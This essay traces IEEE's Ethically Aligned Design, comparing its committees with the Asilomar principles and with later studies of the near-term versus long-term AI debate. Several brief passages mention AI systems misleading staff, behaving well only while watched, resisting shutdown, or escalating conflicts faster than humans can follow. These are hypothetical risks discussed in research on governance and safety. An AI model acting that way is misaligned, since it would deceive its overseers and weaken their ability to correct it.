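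The two documents differ in content largely because they differ in form. Almost every Asilomar principle is a single sentence with no references, and people could endorse the whole list by signing it. Some principles include qualifications that make them easier to accept. Under Principle 6, for instance, AI systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible". Others don't specify who should act. Under Principle 18, for example, an arms race "should be avoided". The AGI committee gave background and references for its advice. IEEE did not ask readers to sign anything, and it released the draft under a licence that let organizations adopt whichever parts they wanted.

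The committee's proposal for review boards would probably not have won 90% support at Asilomar, because a detailed proposal gives people more to object to. But a principle without details is hard to apply. Lin, who supported the list, thought clarifying it would take work, and expected "a rough ride" if principles were the main defence against misuse of AI.

### Two systematic comparisons

By the end of 2018 there were enough sets of AI principles for researchers to compare them systematically. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, collected 27 sets, including Asilomar's, and checked them for ten topics, such as privacy, fairness, safety and AGI/ASI. They chose keywords for each topic by hand, then added related words using word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. For each keyword,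 they ranked other words by similarity and kept those that came before the first word with an obviously different meaning. They counted a set as covering a topic if any of the topic's words appeared in it even once.

Only one of the 27 sets covered all ten topics. Most did not cover AGI or ASI, and Zeng and colleagues recommended that future principles include long-term planning for both. The Asilomar list clearly meets this standard, since Principle 23 begins with the word "superintelligence". But the method detects whether a topic is mentioned, not how deeply it is treated, and the results can be misleading when a word has more than one meaning. Zeng and colleagues pointed out that "race" means competition in the Asilomar list but refers to bias against people in a trade union's principles.

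In a second comparison, which used human judgement, Clarke (2019), in *Principles for AI*, scored 22 documents against 50 principles for responsible AI. He had compiled the principles from those documents and eight broader ones on the ethics of information technology. A document received one point for each principle it reflected at least modestly. The Asilomar list scored 11, IEEE's document 3, and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics 5. The highest scorers included the European Parliament's recommendations on robotics, with 16, and a position paper by the Greens in that parliament, with 17.

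IEEE's score is so low partly because Clarke counted only the General Principles chapter of version 2 and its summary, about a dozen pages on human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency and misuse. Zeng and colleagues also used only the General Principles. This was reasonable for comparing short lists, because the rest of EAD is not written as a list, but both studies therefore compared everything FLI's conference had agreed on, including its five longer-term principles, with a part of EAD that excluded the AGI chapter. Neither result is evidence that EAD neglected superintelligence.

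## Present-day ethics and long-term safety in one document

Two of the Initiative's committees used the word "alignment" for different problems in the first draft of EAD. The Embedding Values committee wanted machines to fit in with the people around them, while the AGI committee wanted people to stay in charge of machines far more capable than any that existed in 2016. Neither committee mentioned the other's account.

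### Two meanings of alignment

The Embedding Values committee observed that norms differ between communities, from families to whole nations, and between jobs within one community. A self-driving car, for example, needs different norms from a hospital robot. The committee therefore thought a universal set of norms was unrealistic. It recommended that designers find out which norms a particular community expects for a particular task, build them into the machine, and then test whether people approve of the result and trust it. The committee worked with norms rather than values because a norm is an instruction to act in a certain way in a certain situation, which engineers can realistically build in. It was much harder to imagine what part of a program would correspond to a value.

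For example, the committee cites a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that committee co-chair AJung Moon had co-founded. The poll asked whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink, and the answer depended on who owned the robot. For the Embedding Values committee, that is a typical alignment problem. The AGI committee would have asked whether the owner could reliably change the robot's instructions, and whether the robot had any incentive to mislead the staff. A robot could fail on both counts even if it handled the drink exactly as its community wanted.

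The Embedding Values committee even doubted that "alignment" was the right word, because it suggests that a machine's norms should resemble human ones. It noted that people expect some things of machines that they do not expect of each other, for instance that a machine will destroy itself if this prevents harm to a human. "Compatibility" might therefore be a better goal. The committee mentioned self-destruction as an ordinary public expectation, whereas the AGI committee treated getting a machine to let people shut it down as an open research problem.

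Both committees also appealed to a "common good principle", but they meant different principles, and IEEE did not warn readers of this. The Embedding Values committee took its version from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics and proposed using it to decide which values come first when the people affected by a product disagree. The AGI committee took its version from Bostrom, whose principle concerns superintelligence.

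The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. Someone can want a hospital robot to follow local customs and also want superintelligence, if anyone builds it, to benefit everybody. But the Embedding Values committee's procedure is hard to apply to a system that acts everywhere at once. The procedure begins by delineating the community, which for such a system is everyone, and people's norms conflict. When norms conflict, the committee advised favouring the values that the larger stakeholder groups share. On a global scale, this could let large populations overrule small ones. The committee did ask for special attention to vulnerable groups, but it did not say how much weight they should get against a majority. The AGI committee had no procedure for finding out which ideals are widely shared.

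### Different harms and remedies

Most of the committees wrote about harms that were already happening or that existing technology made possible. The Embedding Values committee warned that a face recognition system trained only on Caucasian faces may fail on everyone else, and that people willingly obey even very strange requests from robots. The Methodologies committee discussed banks that cannot explain why they refused a loan. People could recognise these problems without a theory of superintelligence, and those affected could describe them.

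The remedies were mostly legal and organizational. The General Principles committee started from human rights treaties and wanted courts and legislatures to clarify who is responsible when a system causes harm. In the executive summary, IEEE proposed human well-being as the "metric for progress in the algorithmic age". The Methodologies committee wanted ethics courses for engineers, as well as senior staff responsible for values. The AGI committee also asked for review boards, but most of its advice was about research into how systems work and how to design them.

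These remedies address different causes of harm. Liability law can change the behaviour of a company that knows how to avoid a harm but doesn't bother. It cannot supply knowledge that nobody has, such as how to make a very capable system reliably accept correction, although it may give companies a reason to pay for the research. Technical control does not prevent misuse, since a bank that fully understands and controls its lending system can still use it to discriminate.

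The committees also approached public fear differently. The General Principles committee wanted to teach people about misuse while minimizing "non-productive" fear. The Economics committee complained that media coverage of robots and jobs alternated between doom and utopia. The AGI committee asked engineers to take seriously a danger that nobody had yet seen.

### Where the committees agreed

The strongest agreement was on transparency. The General Principles committee wanted it for users, certifiers, accident investigators, courts and the wider public, and accepted that each would need something different. A care robot might have a "why-did-you-do-that button", while an investigator would need a record like the one from an aircraft's black box. The first item in its further reading on the subject was a 2013 MIRI piece about transparency in safety-critical systems.

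The General Principles committee also wanted the makers or users of autonomous systems to register basic facts about them, including the training data and the "optimization goal/loss function/reward function". The AGI committee feared developers would get that last item wrong. A register would let outsiders read the objective, but they might still miss what it left out.

The Methodologies committee started from a premise similar to the AGI committee's. It expected that, for the foreseeable future, developers would be unable to guarantee that a system would work exactly as intended in every circumstance. Its examples were consumer products, such as Jibo, a companion robot that was supposed to watch children, and cars that downloaded new parking software without independent review.

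Several committees concluded that developers should not be the only judges of their own systems. The Embedding Values committee wanted regulators, users and designers to define a minimum level of "value alignment" that a third party could check before deployment. This could work alongside the AGI committee's review boards, because a board that follows a project throughout can see decisions that an inspector of the finished product would miss.

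### The weapons chapter

The chapter on autonomous weapons brought the two groups closest together. Mallah chaired its committee, which included Stuart Russell, who shared his concern about advanced AI. They worked with Noel Sharkey and Peter Asaro, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Other members included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath, a robotics company that had publicly opposed "killer robots".

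These people could work together without agreeing about superintelligence. The committee wrote that the autonomy it was worried about was no more complicated than that of a chess program, which makes moves its programmers did not choose in advance. Weapons with that much autonomy raise questions about human rights and legal responsibility, the usual concerns of near-term AI ethics, and also about keeping control of a fast and unpredictable system.

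The committee showed how hard it is to define control. Suppose a human operator approves a weapon's request to fire, but several minutes pass before it fires, and the situation may have changed. Requiring the operator to check again could overload them at a critical moment. Using the weapon's software to determine whether enough has changed gives the machine part of the human's decision. A requirement for a "human in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the human is approving and how long the approval lasts.

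The committee also described a larger danger, that autonomous weapons on opposing sides could react to each other faster than commanders could understand and escalate a conflict that nobody wanted. It compared this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. It blamed the tendency of AI in competitive settings to maximize its goals without enough safeguards. This is very close to the AGI committee's argument about objective functions, but it applies to much simpler machines. The weapons committee also feared that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction once the number used in an attack no longer depended on the number of people available to manage them. It called the precedents dangerous in the "medium-term", a period that the usual division into near-term and long-term leaves out.

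The committee drew its remedies from both traditions. It wanted meaningful human control over individual attacks, and audit logs so that someone could be held responsible. It also wanted designers to build this control into the weapon's operational hardware, so that nobody could easily convert it to full autonomy later. It suggested limited ammunition and "circuit breakers" to slow escalation. It asked both humanitarian organizations and people concerned with AI safety to contribute to standards for checking such weapons.

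This is good evidence that the two groups could produce detailed advice together, but weaker evidence that they could have agreed on AI in general. Sharkey, Asaro and FLI already opposed autonomous weapons, and it is easier to agree on something to prevent than on which values a machine should have.

### What separate committees gained and lost

IEEE gave each subject to its own committee, so neither side had to persuade the other. The same document could therefore include a section by the Embedding Values committee that rejects universal norms and, a few pages later, one by the AGI committee that appeals to the ideals of all humanity. Bourgon and Tallinn belonged to the Embedding Values committee, but their membership doesn't show whether they accepted its position.

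Having the committees write separate chapters probably made the AGI chapter possible. If all the committees had needed to approve a single text, members who doubted that AGI was worth discussing could have cut the subject to a paragraph or removed it. Separate chapters also let specialists write in detail.

Because its chapters were separate, EAD gave developers no help when its recommendations conflicted. For example, a community might want a care system that obeys its local administrators without question, while the AGI committee wants good outcomes that don't depend on the operators' virtue. A developer could cite EAD in favour of either design. The separation also let IEEE leave the AGI and weapons chapters out of the First Edition in 2019 without rewriting the argument in the rest.

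### What readers objected to

IEEE received more than seventy submissions on the second draft. They came from many individuals and from organizations such as Intel, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and GoodAI, a Czech company trying to develop general AI. Sixteen came from groups of engineering students at the University of Virginia. The people who chose to write were not a representative sample of engineers, so their comments are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of opinion.

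Emil Vlad, a professional engineer, agreed in theory with a recommendation in the AGI chapter but objected that companies often failed to follow such advice even for the automated systems they already made. He blamed managers more than engineers, because managers, under pressure from customers and competitors, used schedule and cost to justify "myopia". He proposed using law and economics to make companies bear the costs of accidents and of damage to health and the environment. He also asked how engineers would manage with more general ethical values if they could not get basic safety into their products.

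This is a serious problem for the AGI committee's advice, which depended on developers choosing to take more care early on. It also links the chapter to present-day AI ethics, because the same commercial pressure that leads a company to skip safety research can lead it to skip a test for bias. Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer at Thomson Reuters, had a related concern about EAD as a whole. He thought trusting industries to regulate themselves had never been wise, and he wanted IEEE to recommend unbiased checks by third parties.

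Vlad also questioned the hope for transparency. He expected some advanced systems to remain unintelligible even if their designs were completely open, because people would build them to solve problems too complex for humans. He saw this as a trade-off between risk and benefit, and thought the people affected should have a say in it. The AGI committee could not have accepted unintelligibility so easily in very powerful systems, because it was relying on developers' understanding to prevent failures.

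Vlad went further than the Embedding Values committee by proposing that engineers make AI systems as ethically neutral as possible and let users load their preferred values as settings. Responsibility would then pass to the user, as it does with a knife. The proposal would handle cultural differences, but it would remove the protection against bad operators that the AGI committee wanted. It also assumes that engineers can specify values precisely enough to load them, which was one of the problems both committees were trying to solve.

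Karen Rivoire, a human resources executive, was more concerned about how people talked about AI. She asked where EAD dealt with the ethics of imagery and wanted an end to pictures of robots taking over. Drawing on sustainability campaigns, she argued that "fear mongering does not work". She was criticizing imagery rather than the AGI chapter itself, though the AGI committee could not warn about a danger it believed was real without frightening some people. The committee might have agreed with some of her criticism, since its second draft warned readers against imagining machines with human motives.

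### The Council on Extended Intelligence

In June 2018, six months after the second draft, IEEE's Standards Association and the MIT Media Lab launched the Council on Extended Intelligence. *Embracing a Future with Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Ito, 2018) traces the idea to a meeting between Joi Ito, the lab's director, and Havens of the Initiative at an Aspen Institute discussion of AI. They soon began drafting the council's mandate. The term "extended intelligence" was meant to replace "artificial intelligence" and to suggest that machines add to what people can do together.

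The founding statement, in MIT Media Lab's *Council on Extended Intelligence*, does not mention superintelligence. The founders wanted people to move beyond "us versus them" stories about humans and machines, and they wanted developers to reduce predictable risks "at the inception and design phase and not as an afterthought". The second aim is close to the AGI committee's advice to build safety in from the start. MIT Media Lab's *A Plea for AI That Serves Humanity Instead of Replacing It* describes practical interests closer to the present, including people's control of their identity as facial recognition spread and the effect of automation on workers' well-being.

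Writing in his own name, Ito more bluntly called the notion of a singularity, in which AI overtakes humans and makes everything they do insignificant, "a religion" in *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future*. IEEE's *Reversing Reductionism with The Council on Extended Intelligence* (2018), which announced a webinar with Ito and Karachalios, similarly objected to the idea that technology would inevitably devalue and replace people.

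This criticism was aimed at people who welcome the replacement of humanity or consider it inevitable. It applies much less well to the AGI committee, which was trying to prevent a bad outcome and thought developers could do so. Still, IEEE's standards arm was comfortable supporting the council, whose best-known leader disliked the way many people talked about superhuman AI, while the Initiative still had a committee on the subject. IEEE did not have to choose between the council and the committee, because neither spoke for IEEE as a whole.

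### Does long-term concern distract from present harm?

The case against giving long-term risks much attention is partly that time and money are scarce. Legislators have little time, research budgets are limited, and a story about human extinction can easily displace one about an unfair benefits decision. The people with the most to lose from present systems often have the least influence over which story gets attention. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 *Nature* editorial, argues along these lines and raises the concern that talk of doomsday lets company executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation. Even someone who thinks the danger from superintelligence is real might reasonably want to begin with harms that have identifiable victims and known remedies.

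The AGI chapter displaced little else in EAD. It filled less than a tenth of the pages the committees wrote for the first draft and took few people away from other work.

The opposing argument is that the two kinds of harm have common causes. A company that trains a hiring system to imitate its past decisions may get one that repeats past discrimination, because the objective left out fairness. The AGI committee feared a similar omission in a much more powerful system. Research into what a model has learned, independent testing, and protection for employees who report problems could help with both. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had both served on the Initiative's committees, argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the division into two camps was a mistake and that the connections deserved more attention. FLI had funded a project on control and responsible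 innovation at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, under Wendell Wallach of the Embedding Values committee.

Present-day harms and long-term risks may need different remedies even when they share causes. A test for racial bias will not detect a system that behaves well only while people are watching, and a reliable off switch doesn't help someone whose employer doesn't want to use it. A government with a fixed budget still has to decide how much to spend on each kind of problem.

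In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone rejected the two-way split because it mixes up four differences. Researchers may be interested in existing or future capabilities, in immediate or distant impacts, in well-understood or speculative problems, and in moderate or extreme harms. The weapons chapter fits neither label, because it dealt with technology that mostly existed and with harms that could be extreme. People who disagree about how likely superintelligence is may still agree about how much attention an extreme harm deserves.

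The claim about distraction is partly testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about the immediate harms than the existential ones.

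Hoes and Gilardi's findings are fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which worry about one danger pushes out worry about the other. Their study did not test the version about scarcity, because it measured the public's stated concerns rather than funding or legislation. Reading headlines takes almost no time, but a parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence cannot spend that month on facial recognition.

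AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work separately. For *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field, and about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. Some separation is normal for any two specialities, so the 80% figure alone does not show hostility. The concentration of links is more worrying, because contact between the fields could fall sharply if a few people stopped working across them. EAD had also depended on such people, including Mallah and Rossi.

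The label "long-term" no longer indicates much about timing, now that a head of government treats loss of control as a matter for current diplomacy. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office in November 2026, Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. The label still identifies a group of researchers and a kind of harm, but "extreme" would describe that harm better.
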